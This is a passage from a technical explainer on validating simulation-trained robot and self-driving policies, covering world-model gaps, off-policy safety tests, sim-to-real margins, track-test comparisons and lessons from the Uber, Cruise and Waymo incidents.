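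Tests in a physical laboratory also cover only the conditions created there. The guarantee assumes that the laboratory and the real rooms come from the same distribution. If the hospital built 1,000 test corridors and kept them all dry, the bound would hold for dry corridors but would not apply to the ward at six in the morning, when the floor is wet.

### Building the simulator from recordings

Engineers can also include features that nobody listed by copying the real place. They can scan a corridor with cameras and rebuild it as a three-dimensional scene, with every trolley, ramp and handrail that the cameras recorded. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, note that such copies often simplify the scene, with approximate geometry, lighting predicted in a separate step, and materials that have fixed base properties. Fixed materials are a problem for a floor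 that is only sometimes wet, because a scan made when the floor is dry produces a permanently dry floor. Cameras also do not measure the floor's friction.

A learned world model can in principle do better, because it learns from recordings how a scene changes after an action. If the recordings include robots skidding on shiny patches of floor, the model may learn that shiny patches are slippery even if nobody has defined wetness as a variable. The policy can then train inside the model's predictions.

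*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes several ways a world model can fail to represent a hazard. The training data may not contain it. The data may also show a scene many times without showing what a particular action does there. For example, a hospital could have thousands of images of wet corridors but none of a robot braking hard in one. Even if the data contains the hazard, the model can discard it when compressing the data, especially if training keeps only what helps to predict reward. The model's memory can also go out of date, so it predicts a clear path where an obstacle has just moved out of sight.

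#### Collisions that the model leaves out

The clearest measurements of how often this happens come from driving. Liu and David remark that simulated data often lacks rare events. Recordings of real traffic often lack them too, because drivers avert most crashes and nearly every dangerous moment in the recordings ends safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested what a world model learns from such data.

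One study tested two existing video models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes that had ended in a real collision. Each model received an image from shortly before the crash and the path the car then took, and generated a video of what happened next. People judged whether the video showed a collision. When the image came from half a second before impact, Vista produced the collision in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%.

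In the other scenes, the most common error was that the car itself left its assigned path, for example by braking in time. In some, the two vehicles moved at the same speed or the scene froze, so the gap never closed. These errors, in which the models removed nothing, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In roughly a quarter, the other road user changed course or vanished. In one example, a van that had hit the car in reality faded away.

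The researchers then trained their own model on about equal amounts of routine driving and accident footage, and gave extra weight to the parts of the image that showed other road users. This model produced the collision in 86% of scenes. The comparison somewhat favours it because its training videos came from the same collection as the test scenes, but the gap is too wide for that to be the whole explanation.

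A model can also generate collisions that didn't happen. On 50 similar clips without a crash, the new model did this in 8%, against 2% for each of the others. On 100 clips of ordinary city driving, no model exceeded 1%. Even 1% is a lot when real collisions are rare. If one situation in a thousand really led to a crash, a model that caught 86% of crashes and had a false-collision rate of 1% would show about eleven crashes per thousand instead of one. Training on it would make a car too cautious, which is safer than making it too bold, but its crash rate couldn't be used as an estimate of the real one.

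The missing collisions affect braking decisions. In six trials, the researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart and used recorded moments to choose between driving on and braking, according to what each model predicted. A human drove the van throughout, so these choices never controlled it. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model's predictions favoured braking every time, but Vista's did so in only 30% of cases. Before the crossing, Vista's predictions always led to the right choice, which was to drive on. The new model's did so in 90% of cases and wrongly favoured braking in the other three.

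#### Outcomes with the wrong odds

A simulator can contain every road user and still make some events too rare. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven video models for this problem on 200 real driving situations. Such testing is difficult because each situation happened only once, so nobody knows the true probabilities.

For each situation, a model generates 16 possible futures. A program measures the same quantity, such as the distance to the car in front after four seconds, in each future and in the real recording, then ranks the 17 values. If the model's probabilities are correct, the real value comes from the same distribution as the generated ones and is equally likely to have any rank. It should therefore be the lowest or highest in 2 out of 17 cases, or 11.8%.

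In fact it did so in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, the car in front braked and was 10.2 metres ahead after four seconds, while all 16 generated futures placed it between 20.7 and 31.9 metres ahead. Some models tended to make the opposite error, placing the car in front too close. Overall, the generated futures resembled one another more than they resembled reality, so a policy trained in them would encounter fewer unexpected events than it would on the road.

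Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model would pass the ranking test if it ignored the situation and drew its predictions at random from everything that had happened in similar ones. They therefore also measured whether the predictions used the situation, and two of the eleven models did worse than random draws.

#### Counting missing objects

Both tests measure wrong outcomes, so they can overlook a missing object that doesn't change the outcome of a clip. *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) comes closer to counting objects. It tracks them through 100 real and 100 generated traffic scenes and records when one appears, disappears, splits in two or merges with another. Objects disappeared slightly more often in the generated scenes. This is weak evidence of error, because real vehicles also drive out of view.

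*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) offers more direct measures for a related problem, errors by programs that describe road scenes in words. Its critical omission rate is the share of scenes in which the description misses at least one safety-critical object, such as a pedestrian or a traffic sign. Its hallucination rate measures how much of the description refers to objects that aren't there. Engineers could apply both measures to a simulator by comparing generated scenes with recordings of what was really present. They would have to keep the two rates separate, because an average over all objects could look excellent even if the few missing ones were pedestrians.

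Another option is an automatic reviewer, such as the one in *WorldLens* (2025), which flags generated driving videos where, for example, the car runs into a parked ambulance or the viewpoint lifts off the ground. Such a reviewer is better at catching impossible events than omissions, because a video that leaves out a cyclist still shows a possible scene.

Recordings can thus supply features that engineers would never have listed, but only if the hazard occurred during recording and the sensors picked up some trace of it. Accident footage exists for cars because so many people drive with dashcams. Nobody has a comparable archive of delivery robots skidding into patients, and a hospital can't deliberately create one. Ji and Filieri's practice simulators, which an agent builds from its own accidents, have the same limitation.

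### Showing that the simulator is good enough

However engineers build a simulator, the York guidance requires them to argue in writing that it can be trusted. They must state which hazards the simulator has to show, which simplifications they made, and why each is acceptable for the question at hand. A simulator may be adequate for one question and useless for another. For example, a simulator in which the gripper drops parts at random can show whether a dropped part would hurt somebody, but not how often the real gripper fails.

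Overall realism is a poor guide to whether a simulator is adequate for safety, because two simulators can look identical on a screen and differ in whether their errors matter. Wang and colleagues propose looking for decision-critical errors, which change a safety-relevant decision, such as which of two plans is safer or whether a plan is acceptable at all. Suppose a policy starts braking 30 centimetres from a person, and a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.6 predicts that the robot will stop in 19 centimetres. If the true coefficient is 0.55, the robot stops in 21 centimetres, and the policy is still acceptable. If the true coefficient is 0.15, the robot needs about 76 centimetres to stop, so it was wrong to accept the policy.

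Vehicle regulators judge simulation tools by their credibility. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum in which many countries agree on technical rules for vehicles. Its guidelines for validating automated driving cover five questions about a manufacturer's simulation tools: what they can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, whether the people using them are skilled enough, and whether they suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Virtual tests are one part of an assessment that also includes track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service.

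To check that the simulator meets the accuracy requirement, the manufacturer runs some scenarios both in the simulator and with a real vehicle, and compares the results. This can reveal a missing feature that nobody suspected, because the real vehicle will behave differently from the simulated one for no apparent reason.

Comparing simulated and real behavior exposes a missing feature only if that feature varies during the physical tests. Suppose the hospital's engineers compare simulated and real braking at 20 randomly chosen places and times. If a tenth of the floors are wet, the chance that all 20 are dry is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the comparison will probably expose the missing wetness. If only one floor in a hundred is wet, the chance rises to 82%, and the simulator will most likely pass. Using the hazard list to choose test places is far more effective than adding random tests, since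 one trial on a freshly mopped floor would reveal the problem.

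## Can a policy be checked against the real world before it acts there?

A hospital that already runs a delivery robot has records of its real corridors, including wet floors. Engineers can use these records to estimate how a new policy would behave there before it controls the robot.

Tangri and Calliess propose a test called Dejavu for checking a policy against the real world before it acts there. The test requires an old policy that already operates safely in the target environment and a candidate replacement trained in simulation. The candidate can come from any training method, including SPiDR or a laboratory stage.

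### Reweighting the old policy's records

Suppose the hospital's old policy chooses its actions partly at random. When the robot meets a person, it decides twice whether to brake. Each time, it keeps its speed with probability 0.1 under the old policy and 0.2 under the candidate. If the robot keeps its speed both times, it hits the person. If it brakes only the second time, it stops in time on a dry floor but hits the person on a wet one. If it brakes the first time, nobody gets hurt. A tenth of the floors are wet, each delivery includes one such encounter, and the limit is 0.05 collisions per delivery.

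The old policy has made 1,000 deliveries, and nobody recorded whether the floors were wet:

| Decisions | Old policy | Candidate | Weight | Collisions recorded | Collisions after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, brake | 81% | 64% | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake, keep speed | 9% | 16% | 1.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, brake | 9% | 16% | 1.78 | 9 | 16 |
| Keep speed, keep speed | 1% | 4% | 4 | 10 | 40 |

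The weight is the probability that the candidate would make those decisions divided by the probability that the old policy would. The candidate is four times as likely to keep its speed both times, so each of those ten collisions counts four times. In total, the candidate would cause 56 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, or 0.056 per delivery, which is above the limit. A simulator with only dry floors would have predicted 0.04 per delivery, and the candidate would have passed.

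This technique is called importance reweighting. For longer episodes, the candidate's cost return is

$$C(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\rho_t\,c_t\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

where π is the old policy and π̃ the candidate. The weight ρ_t includes only the decisions up to step t, because later ones can't affect a cost that the robot has already incurred.

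The factors multiply over hundreds of decisions, so a few episodes can end up with enormous weights. Dejavu therefore caps each weight, at about 2.72 in the experiments. Training in simulation also penalises the candidate for departing from the old policy, which keeps the weights close to 1. This severely restricts each update, so a large improvement takes many small updates. For example, if the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step of a 1,000-step episode, the candidate could raise the probability of one action to only about 51.6% before weights of 2.72 became common.

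### When are there enough records?

The weighted average may be too low by chance, so the engineers need an upper bound on the candidate's true cost return. They also want to check this bound after every new batch of records and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't allow this, because each extra check is another chance for the bound to be wrong. Dejavu uses a bound that, with high probability, is correct at all the checks simultaneously.

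The bound works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each recorded episode, bets that its weighted cost will be below some value m:

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n\,(m-Y_n)\big).$$

K_n is the capital after n episodes, and Y_n is the weighted cost of episode n, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The gambler sets the stake λ_n before seeing Y_n. If the true average is m, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the true average is higher, the bets are worse than fair, so the bound still holds. A capital of 1/α is therefore strong evidence that the true average is below m.

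The engineers set m to the cost limit, rescaled in the same way and reduced slightly to allow for costs after the recordings end. They deploy the candidate once the capital reaches 1/α. In the experiments' first test, α was about 0.019, so the capital had to grow to 53 times its initial value.

Tangri and Calliess also derive a lower bound on the average number of episodes a test needs. Suppose a collision ends the delivery, the limit is 0.05 and there is no discounting. A candidate with a true collision rate of 0.03 then needs at least about 1,060 recorded deliveries on average, and one with a true rate of 0.045 needs at least about 12,000. These deliveries add no risk, because the old policy would have made them anyway. But a safe candidate close to the limit may fail the test because there are too few recorded deliveries.

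The simulator's quality doesn't affect the guarantee. A poor simulator tends to produce candidates that are less safe than they seemed in training, and these either need more records to pass or never pass.

### One error budget for all future updates

A hospital may update its policy for years, and even a small chance of error in each test would add up. Dejavu therefore limits the total probability of ever approving an unsafe policy. In the experiments this limit was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. Dejavu assigns half of the 7.5% to replacing the first policy, a sixth to replacing the second, a twelfth to replacing the third, and so on, so the total never exceeds 7.5% however many updates there are.

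Tests with small shares of the error budget need more data, so Dejavu also reuses shares. When a candidate passes, its test's share carries over to the next test. This is valid because if the candidate was safe, its test could not have approved an unsafe one and so used none of the budget. If the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors don't count. During an unbroken run of approvals, the share per test settles at about 4.8% instead of shrinking towards zero.

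When a candidate fails, the engineers can test the next one on the same records, but they must decide how to divide the allowance among these tests before recording begins. They also may not use the current policy's records to train or choose a candidate, since it would then be fitted to its own test. *Physical AI* lists three uses for scarce real data: training policies, calibrating simulators and validating the results. Under Dejavu's rules, engineers can use the current policy's records only for validation, but they can use records from earlier policies for training and calibration.

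### Three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with 20 training runs each. A second simulator, the target environment, stood in for the real world, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot incurs a cost when it exceeds 3.21 metres per second, and its motors are stronger in the target environment than in training. In PointGoal, a robot has to avoid 16 hazard regions, and its motors also respond one step late in the target environment but not in training. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid and moves as intended half the time in training but only 30% to 40% of the time in the target environment.

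| Task | Cost limit | Target-environment steps used | Average weight after capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

At fifty decisions a second, 9.57 million steps would take about 53 hours of continuous operation. That is feasible for a robot that is working anyway, but the unsafe events in these tasks are much more frequent than collisions in a hospital.

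Dejavu met its safety guarantee in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. High-confidence policy improvement, an older test based on reweighting, was also safe but hardly improved the policy. CPO, which learned directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit. SPiDR stayed safe without using real data for training, but the researchers had to tune its penalty for each target environment.

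### What the guarantee covers

In the hospital example, reweighting gave the right answer although nobody had recorded wetness. Tangri and Calliess assume that policies observe the full state, but their method also works with hidden features. Let s be the full state, including wetness, and o the part that the robot observes and records. The ratio of an episode's probabilities under the two policies is

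$$\frac{P(s_0)\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_0)\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_t\frac{\tilde\pi(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid o_t)} .$$

The unknown dynamics cancel, including any hidden features. The records contain the effects of wetness in the right proportion, so the engineers don't need to know that it exists. This is an advantage over any method that relies on a list of safety-relevant features.

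The cancellation requires both policies to act only on what the robot records. Suppose the old policy used unrecorded readings from a wetness sensor and always braked at the first decision on wet floors. It still kept its speed at that decision in 10% of all deliveries, but only on dry floors. The nine collisions from late braking on wet floors would disappear from the table, and the candidate's estimated collision rate would drop to 0.04. Its true rate would still be 0.056, because the candidate ignores wetness. The same problem arises if a nurse who could see the wet floor steered the robot during the recordings.

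The records must also contain the harm. If the robot's bumper registers only half of all collisions, the candidate's estimate is 0.028, and the candidate passes. The test also does not count any harm that the cost leaves out, such as noise at night.

If the old policy never tried an action, the records cannot show where that action leads. In this example, an old policy that always braked first would never have hit anybody, so the weighted estimate for the bolder candidate would be zero. Dejavu's assumptions exclude this case, and engineers can detect it because the weights should average 1 but here would average only 0.8. The requirement is hard to meet in practice, because many existing controllers never act at random, and a very cautious one provides little evidence about bolder policies.

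Capping the weights can also make a candidate look safer than it is. In the hospital example, a cap of 2.72 reduces the weight of the last row from 4, so the total drops from 56 collisions to about 43. The unsafe candidate passes, although the average weight is still 0.987. (Capping every factor separately would be worse. With a cap of 1 on each, the estimate would be 18 collisions, fewer than the old policy's own 19.)

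Dejavu's proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap, but the average weights in the three benchmarks show that some did. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on the resulting error. If the lost weight were spread evenly over the steps of an episode, this bound would be about 20 for HalfCheetahVelocity, 8 for PointGoal and 1.3 for IcyLake, compared with cost limits of 5, 8 and 1.4. The actual errors were probably much smaller, because the bound assumes the highest possible cost whenever a weight is capped. Still, the lifetime guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, which show only that the method worked well in three simulated tasks. A higher cap would reduce the error but require more records.

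The guarantee also assumes that the target environment stays the same. A policy approved on records from a dry month may break the limit in a month with more mopping. Tangri and Calliess leave changing environments to future work.

Like the CMDP definition, the guarantee limits an expected total cost, whereas many robot specifications limit the probability of a collision during an episode. Engineers could use Dejavu to limit that probability by recording a cost of 1 for the first collision only, without discounting. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a training method to both kinds of limit and applies it to a humanoid robot and a small drone.

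### Cautious trials on the real robot

A hospital buying its first robot has no old policy, so somebody has to try a new one on the real machine. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) reduces the risk by preparing many policies in simulation and choosing carefully among them. In the main experiment, a robot arm hits an ice hockey puck towards a target on a table. The puck must stay at least 10 centimetres from the edge, and the friction is unknown.

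In simulation, an evolutionary search collects policies that send the puck to as many different places as possible. It tests each policy under several friction values and records the worst safety score, here the puck's smallest distance from the edge. For each place, it keeps the policy with the best worst-case score.

On the real table, two statistical models predict each policy's reward and safety score. They start from the simulated values and correct them after every hit, on the assumption that policies with similar outcomes need similar corrections. The robot may try a policy only if

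$$\mu-\kappa\sigma\;\ge\;\lambda,$$

where μ is the predicted safety score, σ its uncertainty and λ the lowest acceptable score. A larger κ means more caution. Among the policies that pass, the robot tries the one with the greatest expected improvement in reward.

If the safety model is correct, κ = 2 limits the probability of a violation to 2.3% per trial. Fifteen independent trials at that risk would still have about a 29% chance of at least one violation.

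Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm eight times, with 15 hits each, and the puck never came too close to the edge. Without real-world corrections to the safety scores, the arm averaged 4.4 violations per experiment. With the corrections but with policies prepared for only one friction value, it averaged 3.0. Varied simulation and real feedback therefore both seem to matter. Zero violations in 120 hits are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. In a simulated task with a different arm, SafeAPT broke the safety limit about once in 60 trials.

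The first trial relies entirely on the simulator because the robot has no real data yet. Later trials correct only for conditions that occur in them. A hospital would also have to hold such trials with dummies in an empty corridor.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let a robot continue to learn in the target environment. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator, and learns a model of the environment that includes its own uncertainty. The robot explores where the model's optimistic predictions show high rewards, but returns to the cautious policy when a pessimistic prediction shows that exploring further could be unsafe. Wendl and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe throughout learning and eventually finds the best policy, and they report successful tests on real hardware.

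Like the shield trained only on dry floors, a model with the same training might switch to the cautious policy too late to prevent a collision on a wet floor. The cautious policy must also be safe in the real corridor. The hospital could check this from that policy's records, as Tangri and Calliess do with their first policy.

### Measuring only the mismatch that matters

Engineers can also measure the simulator's error and add a safety margin to cover it. The usual margin is the greatest distance between the paths of the simulated and the real system, over all scenarios and controllers. If a controller avoids obstacles enlarged by this distance in the simulator, it also avoids the original obstacles in the real world.

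Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers*, show that this margin is often larger than necessary. They consider only cases in which a controller is safe in the simulator but fails in the real system. Their margin is the largest clearance the simulator showed in any of these cases. They prove that, for common types of controller, no smaller margin applied equally everywhere would be enough.

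Suppose the hospital's simulator has only dry floors. A robot that starts braking just under 76 centimetres from a person stops 57 centimetres short in the simulator, but on a wet floor in the hospital it hits the person, so the margin is 57 centimetres. If the simulator had only wet floors and the real ones were dry, the stopping points would still differ by 57 centimetres, but the margin would be zero because every policy that was safe in the simulator would also be safe in the hospital.

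Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated drone that had to stay between floor and ceiling. The usual margin was 0.30 whether their model understated or overstated the drone's thrust. The new margin was 0 when the model understated the thrust and 0.10 when the model overstated it.

Since nobody can test every scenario, the researchers estimate the margin from a random sample. With 2,964 scenarios, they can be 99.9999% confident that a controller that looks safe with the margin will fail in at most 1% of scenarios drawn the same way.

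In a second test, the model consisted of simple equations for a car's motion, and a detailed simulated car with a camera stood in for the real system. The car had to stay within 50 centimetres of the lane's centre while following another car. It failed in 445 of the 2,964 scenarios, which gave a margin of 34 centimetres, so the modelled car had to stay within 16 centimetres of the centre. The researchers found that the failures occurred when the car in front hid a lane marking and the vision program misjudged where the lane was. The model had no camera, so the comparison revealed a missing feature that nobody had listed.

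A single margin for all situations is still crude. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) proposes a measure of the gap that varies with the state and the command. This measure compares a mathematical model with a detailed simulator, so it leaves out any difference between that simulator and the real world.

Ghosh and colleagues derive their margin from failures, so somebody has to run the real system until it fails. In both of their tests, a simulator stood in for the real system, so the 445 failures harmed nobody. A hospital would need to run the tests with dummies in a closed corridor, after wetting part of the floor.

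## What do track tests and driverless-car accidents show?

Researchers have already run tests like those the hospital would need, using a full-size driverless car and a pedestrian dummy on closed roads. They ran the same scenarios in a simulator, so they could count how often a simulated result of "safe" or "unsafe" matched the real one. Accidents on public roads can also reveal hazards that the engineers never put into a test.

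### The same scenario, simulated and real

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far she walks before hesitating, and how long she hesitates. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of her.

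Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The researchers picked seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track:

| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation and track verdicts agreed in 19 of the 23 runs, and in one of the unsafe runs the car hit the dummy. The most worrying disagreement is the only run that was unsafe on the track after its case had passed in simulation. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

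In 15 track runs of cases the simulator had passed, one was unsafe. The simulator passed 98% of all cases, so if the same share of them were unsafe on the track, they would outnumber the unsafe runs among the failed cases by about five to one. The true share is probably much lower, because the researchers chose three of the five passed cases they tested for being close to danger.

The simulator included all three quantities that defined the scenario, so the disagreements had other causes. A person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, the car's starting position varied with GPS error, and the simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one. Even when the researchers ran the simulator with the timings measured on the track, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one. They suspect that the simulator misjudged the effect of a slight uphill slope, which would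 be an error in the dynamics. They did not measure how much each cause contributed.

The track results also varied widely between runs. In one case, the closest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. A single physical run is therefore weak evidence for or against a simulated result.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) gave up some realism to get many more runs. They used a one-sixteenth-scale car that had to stay on an 11-metre track. They disturbed its camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and altered brightness, each at five strengths. They tested three neural networks this way, which made 285 configurations, and ran each once in simulation and once with the physical car.

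The outcome was equally severe in simulation and on the physical track in 165 configurations (58%), worse on the track in 76, and worse in simulation in 44. Of 86 configurations that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the track. That share is much higher than in the study by Fremont and colleagues, although many of the disturbances here were extreme.

The simulator also overstated some dangers. The researchers tested 36 configurations with adversarial images, which contain small patterns designed to make a network steer the wrong way. The outcome was worse in simulation than on the physical track in 16 of them, and worse on the track in none. Real camera images are noisier, which seems to weaken the attack. Whether this simulator overstates or understates danger therefore depends on the kind of hazard.

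Stocco and colleagues trained each network twice, once on simulated images for the simulated car and once on real images for the physical one. Each comparison is between two similar policies, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in training. They suggest other causes, including unrealistic images, delays between a command and the car's movement, and changes in friction and battery voltage, but did not test them separately.

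The researchers found that they could use the network's uncertainty about its steering during each simulated run to choose which simulated passes to check physically. The 42 passes with higher uncertainty included 21 of the 25 that failed physically, so checking only those 42 would have halved the number of physical checks and missed four failures.

### Was it the sensors or the motion?

A more recent study, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), separated these causes by testing a small car in two setups that combined real and simulated parts. In the first, the real car moved around a real room, but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving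 Systems Testing* (2026) points out that a test can also combine the two by having a real vehicle drive among virtual traffic.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One steered directly from camera images, using a network trained on real ones. The other used lidar to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane:

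| System and scenario | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
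| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

The full simulation had the same failure rate as the real car in three of the six settings, all of which had no failures. In the other three, the simulated car passed every time in the two settings where the real car failed, and failed in the one where the real car never did. Mixed reality matched the real failure rate in all six settings.

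The simulator gave wrong verdicts because its images looked too different from those the camera system had learned from. The simulated car's left turns were also about 45% too tight on average, and its braking distance was 12% too short. But these errors don't explain the wrong verdicts, because the system still failed every hard run when it was tested with simulated images and the real car's motion, as it had in the full simulation.

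To find out why the lidar system failed, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight hard runs, as did the simulated one. The system had failed because it detected obstacles too late, a problem that did not appear in simulation because the simulated lidar data was unrealistically clean. The researchers also think that the simulator's unchanging visuals concealed how much the background of the unfamiliar room would confuse the camera system.

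These results come from one small car, with as few as three runs per setting and a simulator that was not photorealistic. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judge a simulator by its purpose, which is consistent with the York guidance. In their view, a simulator that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception.

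Mixed reality could suit the hospital well. The real robot would drive down the real corridor while its software received sensor data with virtual patients added. If it skidded on a wet floor, it could hit a virtual patient without hurting anyone. The engineers would not have to model the wetness, but they would have to run the test when the floor was wet.

### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

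In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, according to the case summary in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to a report on the NTSB's findings in the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Its software did not predict that a person would cross the road away from a crosswalk, and it kept changing how it classified her. Each change reset the record of her movements, according to *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, so the software did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

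The car was then travelling at about 64 kilometres per hour, a speed at which it covers 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and needs about 23 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.7. In 1.2 seconds it covers only 21 metres, which is too short a distance to stop in. The sensors had therefore supplied the necessary information in time, but the software had discarded some of it. The ancestor rule would have kept her direction of travel, because that determined whether she would be in front of the car.

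Several other safeguards were missing. *Blind Spot* recounts that Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically. The safety driver was watching a video, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). We cannot tell from the crash which of these failures, if corrected alone, would have saved Herzberg.

To expose the problem, a simulator would have had to include people who cross away from crosswalks, but that might not have been enough. Many simulated tests give the planner each object's correct position and label, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did when they bypassed the lidar. In such a test, the software would not have kept relabelling the pedestrian and losing her tracking history. To reproduce that failure, the simulator would have had to generate realistic sensor data and pass it through the same labelling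 software.

According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This suggests the company fixed the known failure, but it does not show that anyone would have thought to test for it beforehand.

### A person under the car

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first and thrown her into the taxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the accident from a law firm's investigation and a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi's software did not adequately represent two facts that mattered for safety.

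The first was that other road users might collide with each other. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. After the other car hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the taxi sent its braking command about half a second later.

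Sources disagree about how much the taxi could have anticipated. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that, according to the technical review, the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman replies that a person stranded in traffic was already a warning sign, and that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. He also points out that Exponent itself lists the failure to anticipate the pedestrian entering the lane as a contributing factor. His argument is persuasive as a criticism of the design, because a car does not have to predict an exact collision to slow down near somebody in danger.

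The second fact was that a person could be under the taxi. She was largely hidden from its lidar at the moment of impact, and the software wrongly recorded a side collision. The taxi stopped, but about a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk of a further crash. It dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. It then stopped because a wheel was slipping, but the software still had not recognised that she was there. Without the slip, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres.

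Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent found no hardware or software faults, which suggests that the parts worked as designed but the design did not cover this situation.

The accident also shows a problem with ending a simulated episode at the first collision, a common simplification that several earlier calculations used. The policy never encounters what happens afterwards, so it cannot learn that staying still may be safest, and no test in the simulator can reveal that it would drive on. In the hospital simulator, an episode should therefore continue after the robot knocks somebody over, with a further penalty for any injury caused by moving again.

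Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said its updated software would have kept the taxi stationary, according to *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. As with Uber, this claim is about an accident whose details were already known. A simulator would have helped only if Cruise's engineers had thought to include people under cars, simulated what the sensors would register, and counted dragging them as a harm.

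### Hazards that the car detected

More recent recalls show that a car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. The closest parallel to the hospital's wet floor happened in April 2026, when an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded road. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other fast roads, according to the report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

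In this case, the car's software represented flood water but did not treat it as a reason to stop. A simulator could have exposed this flaw only if it included floods and made deep water dangerous. As an interim fix, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when flooding was more likely. This limited the conditions in which the cars operate but did not improve how they drive through water.

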